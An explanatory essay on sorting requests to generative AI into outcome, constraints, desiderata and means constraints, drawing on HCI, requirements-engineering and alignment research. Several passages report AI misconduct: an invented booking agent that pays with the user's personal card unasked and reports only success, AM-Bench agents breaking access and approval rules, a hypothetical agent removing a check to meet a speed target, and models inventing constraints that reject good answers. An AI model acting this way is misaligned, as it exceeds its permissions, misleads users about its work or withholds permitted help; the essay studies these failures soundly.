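# Outcome, constraints and desiderata in specifying what an AI should produce

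## The outcome a user asks for and the further conditions on it

A request to a generative AI system usually has two parts. One describes the thing the user wants, such as a picture, a program or a report. The other adds conditions the thing should meet, such as no text in the picture or code that a beginner can read. In 2023 the human-computer interaction researcher Michael Terry and his co-authors called the first part the outcome specification and the second the specification constraints and desiderata (a desideratum is something one would like to have). Both names come from their account of specification alignment, their term for how a user and an AI system agree on what the system should produce.

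Suppose one user asks for a TODO app, a program for keeping a list of tasks, in HTML and JavaScript, with code that a beginner can read. Another asks for a poster of a lighthouse at dusk, with exactly three boats, no text and a muted palette. The outcome specifications are the TODO app and the poster of the lighthouse. The other details narrow down which apps and posters the users would be happy with. Where the outcome ends and these further conditions begin is debatable, since the three boats are also part of the picture.

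Users of older software had less need to state further conditions, because they made the thing themselves. Someone who wants exactly three boats on a poster can draw three in a drawing program and stop, without ever stating the number. An image generator does the drawing for the user, so it can respect the condition only if the user states it or the system guesses it.

This way of working is now common. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviews 198 interactive AI systems for open-ended work such as writing, coding and design. Where a system worked from a distant end state, users mostly described that state in one free-form utterance and left the means to the system. Ram and colleagues also call this "outcome specification", but they mean a way of communicating. They would probably classify a checkable detail such as the number of boats differently.

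### Stating, confirming and refining a request

Terry and co-authors start from a cycle of three steps: the user gives input, the system processes it, and the user assesses the output. At the input step, the user and system have to agree on what to produce, which is specification alignment. During processing, the user may want some control over how the system does this, which the authors call process alignment. At the output step, the user needs help verifying and understanding what the system has made. The outcome specification and the conditions on it both belong to the first step.

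Specification alignment in turn has three parts. First, the user states the request or the system infers it, as when a code editor suggests the next lines from the ones already on the screen. Second, the user confirms that the system's interpretation matches what they meant. Third, if it doesn't match, they refine it until it is close enough. For the poster, a system might reply with a restatement: a lighthouse at sunset, three sailing boats, no lettering, soft blues and greys. The user realises that they wanted fishing boats and says so. Confirmation can also come during the work or after it. The match need not be perfect. The user should be reasonably certain that the system has interpreted the request correctly, but when a wrong attempt does little harm, settling everything in advance may not be worth the effort.

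*SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026), a position paper that adopts the three kinds of alignment from Terry and co-authors, gives an invented example. A user at Columbia University wants an "affordable and convenient" flight to the Washington area. The booking agent, an AI system that acts on the user's behalf, asks whether a flight from LaGuardia for under $400, leaving between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., would do. The user answers that JFK is fine if it saves at least $100. The outcome, a booked flight to Washington, stays the same throughout, and only the conditions are refined. "Affordable" becomes a maximum price, and "convenient" becomes the saving for which the user would accept a farther airport.

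Terry and co-authors give "Write a TODO app" as an example of an underspecified request, meaning one that leaves open something the user cares about. One user might want a page to learn programming from, while another might want a tool that a team of ten can share. Even a system that is very good at writing TODO apps could not tell from the request which one the user wants. Sometimes the user also needs to learn what the system can't do. If they want the app in a programming language that the model's training did not cover, the system can tell them so, and they can then change the condition or take the job elsewhere.

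The paper separates how a system interprets a request from how well it carries it out. An image generator capable of photorealistic pictures may still do badly on specification alignment if it omits details the user requested. Another may include every detail and produce a poor picture. The separation is useful because the remedies differ. Suppose a user asks for a poster with three boats and gets two. If the system took the request to mean "some boats", the user should state the number more firmly. If it took the request to mean exactly three and drew two anyway, rewording will probably not help much, and the user does better to try again, edit the picture or switch to another model. The paper's example is a bit too simple, because a missing detail can come from bad drawing as well as from a misreading, and the user can't tell which from the picture alone.

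When Terry and co-authors revised the paper in 2024, they dropped the split between outcome and constraints from their table and their definition of specification alignment. The revised definition refers only to a specification of the desired outcome. Readers who want the terms "outcome specification" and "specification constraints and desiderata" need the 2023 version.

Advice to people who use these systems for work makes a similar split. OpenAI's *Best practices*, a guide to the coding agent Codex, recommends that a prompt give the goal, the context, the constraints and a "done when" condition. For longer jobs, OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* lists six items, including the outcome, the constraints (what must not get worse while Codex works) and the boundaries (which files, tools and data it may use).

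OpenAI's example is a shop's checkout service. The user wants its p95 latency, the time within which 95% of requests finish, to fall below 120 milliseconds while the correctness tests keep passing. An improvement from 180 to 135 milliseconds doesn't achieve the outcome. If latency falls below 120 but the tests fail, the outcome is achieved but the constraint is broken. OpenAI counts the job as unfinished in both cases. It makes the same division between outcome and constraint for practical reasons, though this is a vendor's advice and includes no figures on how much the division helps.

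### Constraints, desiderata and means constraints

Terry and co-authors put constraints and desiderata under one heading. The two differ enough to need separate definitions, and conditions on how the system works need a third definition.

- A constraint is a further condition on the output that the output either meets or fails, and without which it is not acceptable.
- A desideratum is a quality that the user would like the output to have, and that it can have to a greater or lesser degree.
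- A means constraint is a condition on how the AI works, such as which sources or tools it may use, as opposed to a condition on what it produces.

The two requests divide as follows, with a means constraint added to each for illustration.

| | TODO app | Lighthouse poster |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome specification | A working TODO app | A poster of a lighthouse at dusk |
| Constraints | In HTML and JavaScript | Exactly three boats; no text |
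| Desideratum | Code that a beginner can read | A muted palette |
| Means constraint | Copy no code from the web | Use only the user's own photographs as references |

The muted palette is a desideratum because palettes can be more or less muted, and because the user would presumably prefer a slightly too bright poster to no poster. A yes-or-no condition can also be a desideratum, with only two degrees, if the user would accept a result that doesn't meet it. For example, the user might like the whole app to fit in a single file but accept two.

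Ram and colleagues take a closely related distinction from the philosophy of action. Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that an intention is more than a strong desire, because an agent weighs desires against one another, whereas an intention settles what the agent will do. Applied to requests, this separates wishes, which a system may weigh, satisfy in part or set aside, from commitments, which it has to satisfy. Ram and colleagues found that the overwhelming majority of their 198 systems did not make this distinction and acted on everything the user conveyed in the same way. Such a system has no principled way to give up a little mutedness for the sake of the third boat.

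Ram and colleagues worked from published descriptions of research systems, so commercial products may do better. Only one person coded each paper outside a shared sample of 50, but the pattern is so lopsided that coding errors are unlikely to account for it.

The definition of a requirement in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) is close to that of a constraint. The paper's instructions for identifying requirements in a dialogue define one as a single success condition for an outcome, which can be externally verified as pass or fail and is framed as mandatory in the dialogue. Methods of implementation do not count, which excludes means constraints. Unlike a constraint, a requirement must also have been stated or adopted as binding by someone in the dialogue. This rule is sensible for a researcher who has only the transcript, but too narrow for the user. Someone who cannot use a poster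 with lettering on it, but forgets to say so, still has a constraint, and their request is underspecified.

Means constraints belong to what Terry and co-authors call process alignment. Their examples include which bodies of code a system may consult, which models or paid services it may call on, and whether the computation runs on the user's machine or in the cloud. A condition is a means constraint if a system could respect it in producing one output and break it in producing an identical one. For example, two identical posters must have the same number of boats, but the system might have looked at other people's photographs when making only one of them. By this test, "in HTML and JavaScript" is an ordinary constraint, even though it sounds like an instruction about tools, because anyone can check it by opening the file.

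Long and Chilton's example of a travel agent shows why the finished product is not enough to judge an AI's work. A user asks the agent to book a flight. The company payment account has expired, so the agent pays with the user's personal card, which it finds saved on the booking page, and reports only that the flight is booked. The ticket is exactly what the user wanted, but the user never gave the agent permission to choose who pays for it.

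Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found experimental evidence of the same gap in *AM-Bench*. They ran AI agents on 48 tasks and checked separately whether the agents completed the work and whether they complied with the constraints, which mostly concerned permitted actions, access and approvals. With full instructions, agents completed the work in 77.0% of runs and both completed it and complied in 76.5%. When the instructions left out the constraints, completion was 77.5%, compliance fell to 4.7%, and no run achieved both. The researchers had put off-limits tools within reach and scored the agents against rules that the instructions no longer contained, so the 4.7% does not estimate how often agents comply in ordinary use. But because completion barely changed, a user who checked only whether the work was done would not have noticed the drop in compliance.

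### The definitions in symbols

A little notation makes the relation between the parts exact. Let y be an output, for instance one finished poster. Write G(y) = 1 if y is the thing the user asked for, and G(y) = 0 if it is not. Give each constraint a function of its own, C_1, C_2 and so on, with C_i(y) = 1 if y meets the constraint and 0 if it fails. Then y is acceptable if

G(y) = 1 and C_i(y) = 1 for every i.

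Each desideratum gets a function D_j(y), which runs from 0 (the quality is absent) to 1 (fully present), and a weight w_j for how much the user cares about it. Among acceptable outputs, the user prefers the one with the higher value of

w_1 D_1(y) + w_2 D_2(y) + …

Means constraints do not appear, because they are not functions of y.

Unacceptable outputs are ruled out before the rest are compared. A poster with two boats and a perfectly muted palette therefore loses to one with three boats and garish colours, because a poster with two boats is not acceptable. The choice between acceptable outputs depends on their weighted scores. Suppose the user of the TODO app would also like it to look good on a phone, but cares twice as much about readable code. A version that scores 0.9 for readability and 0.4 for looks gets 2 × 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2, which narrowly beats the 2.1 for a version that scores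 0.6 and 0.9.

Long and Chilton give a third flight example, which fits the first step. "Your flight is confirmed" means that G(y) = 1. But if the flight lands half an hour after the user's deadline, one of the C_i(y) is 0 and the booking is unacceptable, however good the price.

The formula simplifies by treating the outcome as all or nothing, although a programmer may get some value from half a TODO app. It also assumes that more of one quality makes up for less of another at a fixed rate. People seldom know these rates and even more rarely state them, unlike the traveller who would go to JFK to save $100. If the system can't produce an output that meets every constraint, the formula has nothing to rank, and the user has to decide which constraint to give up.

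## How to sort a request into outcome, constraints and desiderata

Before anyone can apply the formula for acceptable outputs, they have to decide which parts of a request belong to G, which to the C_i and which to the D_j, because requests don't come already sorted. Suppose a user types: "Write me a working TODO app in HTML and JavaScript. I need to be able to add tasks, and the list has to survive closing the browser. Keep the code readable for a beginner, make it look good on a phone, and don't copy code from the web."

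Four questions, put to each item in turn, do most of the sorting:

1. Could an output achieve the outcome and still fail this item, and could another output satisfy both?
2. Would failure make the output unacceptable, or only worse?
3. Why does the user want it?
4. Does it concern the product or the way of making it?

### Working through the TODO app

An item is separable from the outcome if the answer to both halves of question 1 is yes. In symbols, some output has G(y) = 1 and C(y) = 0, and another has G(y) = 1 and C(y) = 1. "In HTML and JavaScript" is separable, because a TODO app in Python is still a TODO app. Being able to add tasks is not separable, because a list that can't take new tasks isn't a TODO app. This item only spells out the outcome, so a check that the app works already covers it. The second half of the question catches contradictions. If the user wanted a TODO app that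 takes no input at all, no output could meet both requirements, and the user would have to change one of them. SWE-Gate, a benchmark for coding agents, builds its tasks on separability.

To tell whether an item is a constraint or a desideratum, the user can imagine an app that fails only that item and ask whether they would still use it. If they plan to put the app on a web page that can run only HTML and JavaScript, a Python version is useless to them, so the language is a constraint. If the app looks cramped on a phone, they will probably use it anyway, so good looks are a desideratum. Some items contain both. A user who asks for a "fast" app may refuse one that takes a minute to open, which makes opening in under a minute a constraint, and may also prefer one second to three, which makes any further speed a desideratum.

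The same words can express different constraints, so asking why the user wants something often changes the item you write down. A user might ask for an app in "HTML and JavaScript" because it has to run in any browser without installation. Then TypeScript, which programmers translate into JavaScript before running it, would do just as well. But if the user asked because a colleague who knows only JavaScript will maintain the code, TypeScript won't do.

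The last question identifies means constraints. "Don't copy code from the web" is a means constraint because a system could write the same lines without copying them.

| Item | Separable from a working TODO app? | If it fails | Likely reason | Product or way of making it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add tasks | No | There is no TODO app | To use the app at all | Product | Part of the outcome |
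| HTML and JavaScript | Yes | Unacceptable | It must run in a browser | Product | Constraint |
| List survives closing the browser | Yes | Unacceptable | Daily use | Product | Constraint |
| Readable code | Yes | Worse | The user may change it later | Product | Desideratum |
| Looks good on a phone | Yes | Worse | Checking the list in a shop | Product | Desideratum |
| Copy no code from the web | Does not apply, as it is not a property of the output | Unacceptable | Worries about licences | Way of making it | Means constraint |

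The column of reasons matters more than it seems to, because what someone needs from a program depends on why they want it. Someone who wants a small program to study, and will never keep a real list in it, wouldn't mind if the tasks vanished overnight.

### Hard cases

*AI Alignment in the Design of Interactive AI* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the distinction, includes a constraint in its own example of an outcome. Its table of definitions illustrates the outcome specification with a functional TODO app "in HTML and JavaScript". Its example of a further condition is that someone new to programming should understand the code. By the separability question, the choice of languages is also a further condition.

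They could fairly reply that an outcome specification describes the desired outcome, and that nothing stops a description from being detailed. But if G means "a TODO app in HTML and JavaScript", then no Python program achieves G, and the language is no longer separable. The question is therefore circular, because its answer depends on how the user first stated the outcome, which is what it was supposed to help with.

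Sorting a request means starting with the barest description that the user would still recognise as what they asked for, and testing everything else against it. A user who asked for a TODO app in JavaScript will say that a Python version is the right thing in the wrong language, but that a JavaScript calculator isn't what they asked for. Elsewhere, Terry and colleagues list the target platform among the details that "write a TODO app" leaves out, so they too can describe the app without naming a platform.

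Readable code is harder to sort. Suppose the user wants to learn programming. They would be happy with a well-explained calculator and have no use for a slick TODO app in dense code. The outcome is now a small program to learn from, which is only worth having if it is readable, and the TODO app is just a suggestion for what the program might do. The wording of the request hasn't changed, but its parts are sorted differently. Terry and colleagues mention code comments as something that helps a user understand the output, but for the learner, comments are part of what they want.

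Image quality seems to be a desideratum that the user didn't state. Terry and colleagues count it as execution and not interpretation, which might seem to put it outside the sorting, but they also call it "the desired quality". Applying the questions gives the same result. A lighthouse poster can have its three boats and still be blurry, a blurry poster is worse than a sharp one (and past some point unusable), and blur is a property of the picture.

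Both descriptions can be right, because sorting a request describes what the user wants, while the split between interpretation and execution explains why they didn't get it.

The line between product and process can also depend on what the user receives. Terry and colleagues put the choice of libraries (ready-made pieces of code) and coding style under process alignment. But if the user receives the code, these are conditions on the product, since anyone who opens the file can see which libraries it uses. If the user receives only a link to the running app, they are means constraints, since two apps could behave identically and use different libraries. Another of the paper's examples, that the AI should not reproduce code from its training data without proper attribution, involves both product and process, because the file shows whether there is a credit line but not whether the system copied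 anything.

### Simon's argument that a goal is one constraint among many

The learner's request raises a doubt about the whole exercise. If a change of purpose can make the outcome and a further condition trade places, perhaps nothing in the items themselves marks one of them as the outcome. Herbert Simon, a political scientist and economist who studied how organisations make decisions, argued for something close to this in "On the Concept of Organizational Goal" (1964). His argument runs roughly as follows:

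1. A course of action usually has to satisfy many requirements at once. Meeting one and breaking the rest is no good.
2. Each requirement does the same job, which is to rule out some of the available actions.
3. People single out one requirement as the goal for one of two reasons. Either it is what motivates them, or they start from it when they look for possible actions and use the others to test what they find.
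4. Both reasons concern the person and their search. Someone else could have a different motive, or start from a different requirement.
5. So the whole set of requirements is the goal of the action, and calling one member "the goal" is largely a matter of convenience.

In Simon's diet example, someone wants the cheapest combination of foods that supplies enough calories, vitamins and minerals. Low cost looks like the goal and the nutrients look like constraints, but a canteen with a fixed budget could describe much the same problem as getting decent nutrition for its money, which makes cost the constraint.

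The formula for acceptable outputs supports him, because swapping G with one of the C_i leaves the same outputs acceptable. Asking whether two items are separable can show that they are distinct, but not which of them is the outcome. A page in HTML and JavaScript can be a TODO app or a calculator, so "TODO app" is separable from "in HTML and JavaScript", just as "in HTML and JavaScript" is separable from "TODO app".

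Premise 2 is the weak one, because "cheapest" ranks diets and doesn't by itself rule any out. A ceiling of $10 a day would turn it into a pass-or-fail requirement, but then a $6 diet and a $9.90 diet would count as equally good. A person who wanted the cheapest would object, though Simon thought people mostly settle for good enough. Low cost is therefore a desideratum, the nutrient requirements are constraints, and the outcome is simply a diet. So the argument casts doubt only on the distinction between the outcome and the constraints, not on the one between constraints and desiderata.

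Some requirements are also more useful starting points than others. An image generator can start drawing from "a lighthouse at dusk" but not from "no text". This makes the choice of starting point less arbitrary than premise 4 suggests, though it is consistent with Simon, who allowed for the difference between generating options and testing them.

Satisfying the constraints can be most of the work even when the goal is clear. In *Bureaucracy in Quest for Feasibility*, Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2012) model the head of an organisation as pursuing an objective under constraints. The bureaucracy deals only with the constraints, and has to make many small decisions without violating any of them. Even this is computationally hard, which is how they explain why bureaucracies rely on past cases. One party can therefore have a goal while another, working on the same problem, has only constraints,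 as one would expect from Simon's account.

There is still a reason to single out one requirement in the set. *Ends and Means in Planning*, an essay by the political scientist Edward Banfield, separates active ends, which someone is trying to achieve, from "contextual" ends, which they aren't seeking but can't sacrifice without loss. A man who burns down his house to get rid of the rats in the cellar achieves his active end but ignores a contextual one. Simon's account explains why the fire was a mistake, since "no rats" was only one of the man's requirements, but it explains less well why he acted at all. The outcome of a request is the active end, what made the user ask, and the only way to find it is to ask what the request is for.

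### Functional and non-functional requirements

Software engineers have argued for decades about a similar distinction. Usually, a functional requirement states what a system should do ("the user can remove an article from the basket") and a non-functional requirement states how it should do it (quickly, securely, on a given platform). Functional requirements don't necessarily correspond to the outcome, or non-functional requirements to the constraints and desiderata.

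In *On Non-Functional Requirements* (2007), however, Martin Glinz reviewed thirteen standards, books and other sources and found no consensus on what "non-functional" means. Two of them, both standards of the engineering body IEEE, didn't define the term. He also makes Simon's point, in passing, that one can regard every requirement as a constraint because it narrows the possible solutions to those that meet it.

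Worse, the same requirement can change category when someone rewords it. Glinz gives the example of a requirement that a system prevent unauthorised access to customer data, which all the definitions count as non-functional. It stays non-functional if an engineer requires the probability of a successful break-in to be below 1 in 100,000. But if the engineer writes that the database grants access only to users with an authorised name and password, the requirement becomes functional, even though it still concerns security.

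Glinz's 2005 paper, *Rethinking the Notion of Non-Functional Requirements*, replaced both terms with four separate facets of a requirement. Two years later he called this too radical, because engineers do need to tell functional concerns from others. He proposed instead to ask why someone stated the requirement, checking three reasons in order and taking the first that applies: to specify the system's behaviour or data, to limit speed or volume, or to specify a particular quality such as reliability. Anything left over is a constraint. The reason stays the same when the wording changes, so the security requirement now stays in the same category.

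This is close to the question about purpose. Glinz also defines a constraint as a requirement that narrows the possible solutions beyond what the other requirements already make necessary. This implies that some solution could meet all the others and fail this one, which is nearly the first half of separability. He classifies requirements by kind separately from whether they are hard or soft, because functional and non-functional requirements can each be either. For example, a search box in the TODO app would be a function, but the user may be willing to do without it. Glinz describes his proposal as mainly theoretical and leaves its practical usefulness to later work.

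Other researchers kept the two classes and concentrated on the soft one. In work that goes back to a 1992 paper by John Mylopoulos, Lawrence Chung and Brian Nixon, a softgoal is a goal, such as "easy to use", with no clear-cut test of whether a system has met it. Engineers instead ask whether a design meets the softgoal well enough, which Simon called satisficing, and record which design choices help or hurt it.

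Softgoals resemble desiderata, but a softgoal is a goal without a clear test, whereas a desideratum is something the user can do without. Loading time can be measured precisely, but it's a desideratum if the user merely prefers a faster app. "The poster must look professional" can't be measured precisely, but it may be a constraint for a law firm.

The best numbers on the dispute come from Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández (2016), in *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?*. They collected 1,841 requirements from five companies, in 11 industrial specifications covering finance, railways and other fields. The companies had labelled 346 of these requirements as non-functional or as some specific quality. The researchers excluded 56 that were out of scope or too vague to understand and split 97 that contained several requirements, which left 530 to classify.

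Eckhardt and colleagues found that 396 of the 530 "non-functional" requirements (74.7%) described the system's behaviour. Of these, 273 concerned behaviour visible from outside and 123 the system's internal workings. The other 134 (25.3%) described how engineers should represent or build the system, for instance which operating system it must run on. Of the 530, 117 (22.1%) were ordinary functions filed under the wrong heading. Eckhardt and colleagues conclude that most "non-functional" requirements are misnamed, and that engineers could handle many of them in the same way as functional ones.

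The exact percentages may be unreliable. The 97 split requirements became 337, so well over half of the items counted come from little more than a quarter of the original requirements. When several people classified requirements independently in a pilot study, they agreed so rarely that the researchers rewrote the scheme, and for the final study two of the researchers classified every item together. They also classified 68 requirements that referred to outside standards as representation because they couldn't consult the standards, so the share that describes behaviour may be too low. The general finding probably still holds, but the researchers didn't measure how often a second pair would have agreed with the first.

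The study is a good reason not to sort a request by "what" and "how". Keeping the list after the browser closes is behaviour, while "in HTML and JavaScript" would fall in the other quarter, with the paper's own example of software that engineers must write in Java. Both are constraints by the separability question, because an app can be a TODO app without either. The results therefore count against equating the outcome with the functional requirements, but not against separating the outcome from the further conditions.

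### What the division is good for

One can accept most of Simon's argument and still keep the division. On this view, no item is the outcome by nature, but once the purpose is settled, the division helps the user check the output and decide what to trade away.

The claim about checking is only half right, because sorting tells the user which items need their own check but not how to check them. According to Glinz, the way to verify a requirement depends on how it is expressed, whatever kind of requirement it is. A requirement stated as a number is verified by measurement, a described operation by a test or review, and a vague quality by somebody's judgement or a prototype. A TODO app can work without being written in JavaScript, so checking that it works doesn't establish which language it uses. Huang and colleagues needed a separate check on compliance for the same reason. Simon could agree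 with all of this, though, because ten distinct requirements need ten checks whichever of them one calls the outcome.

Trade-offs are a better reason to treat the outcome differently from the other items. If a system can't deliver everything, the user may decide to accept a Python app, which only revises the request. Giving up the TODO app would abandon the request, because the user would be left with a readable page that works on a phone but does nothing they need. The section on conflicts covers how to trade one item against another, but the user has to know which item the others depend on before any such rule can help. The learner would give up the TODO app first and the readable code last, so a system that treats them as someone who wants to keep a task list will give up the wrong item.

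The labels also affect how people work, sometimes for the worse. Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández surveyed 103 practitioners for *On the distinction of functional and quality requirements in practice* and found that development differs strongly between the two classes, for example in testing. In their study of specifications, Eckhardt and colleagues cite earlier research in which engineers neglected non-functional requirements, and mention projects where keeping the two kinds in separate documents led to failed acceptance tests. A user who lists constraints separately runs the same risk if they or the AI system then treat that list as optional.

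It's unclear how consistently people would answer the four questions. Agreement was low among people classifying requirements in the pilot study, and often only the user knows the purpose. If a user can't decide whether "in HTML and JavaScript" belongs to the outcome or to the constraints, either choice will do as long as they check it, because the same apps are acceptable either way. Confusing a constraint with a desideratum does more harm, because the system might reject a good app for looking cramped on a phone or deliver one in a language the user can't run.

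## What to state and what to leave the AI to infer

The request for a TODO app in the last section had six items, and the user could easily add dozens more. For example, ticking off one task shouldn't delete another, and the text shouldn't be white on a white background. The user would reject an app that failed either requirement, but hardly anyone writes such requirements down, because a competent programmer would take them for granted.

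Users leave out other conditions because they haven't thought of them. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, explain how this happens to developers who build products on language models, such as a travel adviser. A developer who tests the adviser on domestic trips won't notice that it leaves out visa reminders, which matter only to people going abroad. Suggesting a dangerous activity is a serious mistake, but it is rare, so the developer may not see it in testing. And it takes some work to notice that the suggested sights are too far apart.

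The harm to the user from leaving conditions unstated depends on how the AI handles them. In theory it may sacrifice them, but in experiments language models often meet them, though not reliably.

### Why an AI might sacrifice what the user leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a human who gives a robot an objective. The human cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The objective includes only some of the attributes, and the robot increases its value as far as it can.

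They prove that if this process settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

Suppose an AI has 10 units of effort to divide between an app's function (f) and its readability (r). The user values the result at √f + √r, so each further unit spent on the same quality adds less. The AI spends 4 units on each in the first draft, and the user asks only for better function.

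| Function (f) | Readability (r) | Score on the stated objective | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

At first the AI spends the two spare units, and the user gains. Then it takes effort away from readability until the result is worse for the user than the draft. The best division, 5 and 5, would have been worth 4.47.

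Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger result, that the human's loss can be as large as you like, under two further assumptions. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that some unmentioned attribute can fall low enough. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that the second assumption may fail. In the example, readability can't fall below zero. If the draft had only 2 units of each quality, it would be worth 2.83, and the final 3.16 would be an improvement. Neth also objects that the first assumption excludes every case with a limit on how bad things can get, although an incomplete objective can do harm in those cases too.

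Mentioning both qualities doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study objectives that include everything the human cares about but trade these things off at the wrong rates. An AI that scores the app as 2f + r counts readability but still puts all 10 units into function, because each unit moved from readability to function adds 2 to the score and subtracts only 1. In their own example, a restaurant agent trained to care about both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction may give up satisfaction entirely. Cross and colleagues prove that such objectives exist but don't estimate how often training would produce one.

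A constraint helps here because the AI can't trade it away. If the user requires at least 4 units of readability, an AI that scores the app as 2f + r will choose f = 6 and r = 4, which is worth 4.45 and is nearly the best possible. For a real app, "every function has a comment explaining it" would protect readability more reliably than "make it readable too".

### How well the theory fits language models

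Unlike the robot, which has no information about what the human wants beyond the objective, a current language model has learned from a great deal of human writing and feedback what people usually want from a program. For example, it will often choose sensible variable names without being asked. A chatbot also usually writes one answer and stops, whereas the robot continues until it has nothing left to gain.

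The assumption that attributes compete is also doubtful. Readable code is easier to debug, so up to a point readability helps function. Leaving text off a poster doesn't make the lighthouse on it any worse. And "more is better" describes many conditions poorly, since a user who wants three boats doesn't want nine.

The theory fits better when an agent works for hours to improve a single number. An agent told only to make a shop's checkout faster might remove a check that slows it down. Listing what must not get worse, as OpenAI advises, is a sensible precaution in that situation.

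Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies are also useful outside their model. One is for the robot to keep every unmentioned attribute as it is, so that any gain on a suitably chosen objective is a gain for the human. They admit that this is hard when the unmentioned attributes are many and unknown. A user can request the same thing with "change nothing else", which works well for edits to an existing program but not at all for a new one.

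Their other remedy is to revise the objective as the work proceeds. The human names the attributes that currently bring the most benefit for the resources they use, lets the robot make some progress, and then chooses again. They prove that this helps as long as the robot wastes nothing and doesn't move too far between revisions. For an app with 2 units of function and 8 of readability, the user can safely ask for function alone until the split reaches 5 and 5. They should then stop asking for function alone, because trading away more readability would make the app worse overall.

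### How often models meet requirements nobody stated

Yang and colleagues measured what language models do with requirements missing from the prompt in three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task, they collected 20 plausible requirements from existing prompts, brainstorming and an analysis of errors, with help from the language model GPT-4o. They then kept each requirement that at least one of three people marked as important.

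Each prompt in the main experiment stated only 10 of the 20 requirements. The researchers rotated the selection so that every requirement appeared equally often. A short program or a judge model then checked each output against all 20. People also checked a sample and agreed with the judge 95.6% of the time.

The researchers tested Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement in more than 98% of its outputs, which the researchers count as guessing it. Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average and by 93.1% in the worst case. So models often met requirements they hadn't "guessed" by this standard, but less reliably.

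Models guessed 70.7% of requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% of those that apply in particular circumstances, such as warning about the weather. They also guessed 65.2% of the requirements taken from developers' own prompts, so much of the developers' effort had apparently gone into asking for things they would have got anyway.

These guesses were unstable. When the rest of the prompt changed, the rate at which models met an unstated requirement varied more than twice as much as for a stated one. Yang and colleagues also compared three versions each of GPT-4o and Llama 3. After an update, the rate at which models met a requirement fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim, and anyone relying on the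 old default would have had no warning.

Stating every requirement doesn't work either. When a prompt contained a single requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time. With 19 in the same prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B. Some requirements conflicted with one another, but compliance with others fell sharply without any obvious conflict. GPT-4o was 81.3% less likely to use analogies and examples when given the long list.

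Yang and colleagues therefore tried choosing which requirements to state. An automatic search tested subsets of the 19 and kept the one that scored best on all 19, whether or not the prompt stated them. For Llama-3.3-70B, this raised the average score by 3.8% and cut prompt length by 41 to 45%. The search dropped 77.0% of the format requirements, as one would expect if the model met them by default.

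The figures are out of date, because all these models are from 2024 or early 2025 and newer ones probably guess more of the requirements. The list of requirements may also be too easy, because a language model helped compile it and may have favoured requirements that language models tend to think of. The instability seems more likely to last, since developers change a model's defaults whenever they retrain it. It matters most to people who use the same prompt thousands of times, because someone who wants one travel plan can read it and ask for a better one.

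### Constraints that follow from the goal

Some unstated conditions should be easy to infer because they follow from the request itself. In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash to be washed. In a later test of 53 models, only five answered correctly every time.

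Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, call the need to bring the car to a car wash a hidden constraint. By the separability question, it belongs to the outcome, because no plan that leaves the car at home gets it washed. A user shouldn't have to state it. But a model that answers "drive" may not have considered this need, since it might recommend driving for every trip. To find out, you also have to ask about going to the car wash to buy a gift card, when walking is fine.

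Li and colleagues first examined seven open-weight models, whose answer probabilities they could read directly. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the answers with those for a trip to a coffee shop. In every model, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both trips. The need for the car only shifted the balance towards driving by a roughly constant amount. Six of the seven recommended walking at 100 metres and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, whereas a model that treated the car as essential would recommend driving at any distance.

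A broader test used 500 prompts and 14 models. When a hidden constraint applied, the models answered correctly 84.2% of the time on average. They did worst, averaging 61.5%, when some object had to be at the destination, as at the car wash. For the other kinds of constraint, such as a shop that doesn't offer the service, the averages ranged from 81.7% to 93.3%.

For the most careful test, CORE-100, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a small edit. Changing "couch" to "lamp", for instance, removes the reason not to carry the object by hand. Five people judged every version, and a pair entered the test only if the edit reversed the action that at least four of them preferred. Ten models answered each version seven times. A model's selectivity is how often it chose the action the constraint calls for when the constraint applied, minus how often it chose that action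 when the constraint didn't apply. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that always gives the same answer.

| | Chose the action when the constraint applied | Chose it when the constraint did not apply | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

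Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint in these scenarios but came fourth of the ten models, because it often applied constraints that weren't there. All ten models invented constraints more often than they missed real ones. An invented constraint can annoy a user as much as a missed one, since it leads the AI to reject good answers. The exception was again constraints like the car wash, which the models often missed. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on the car, they answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

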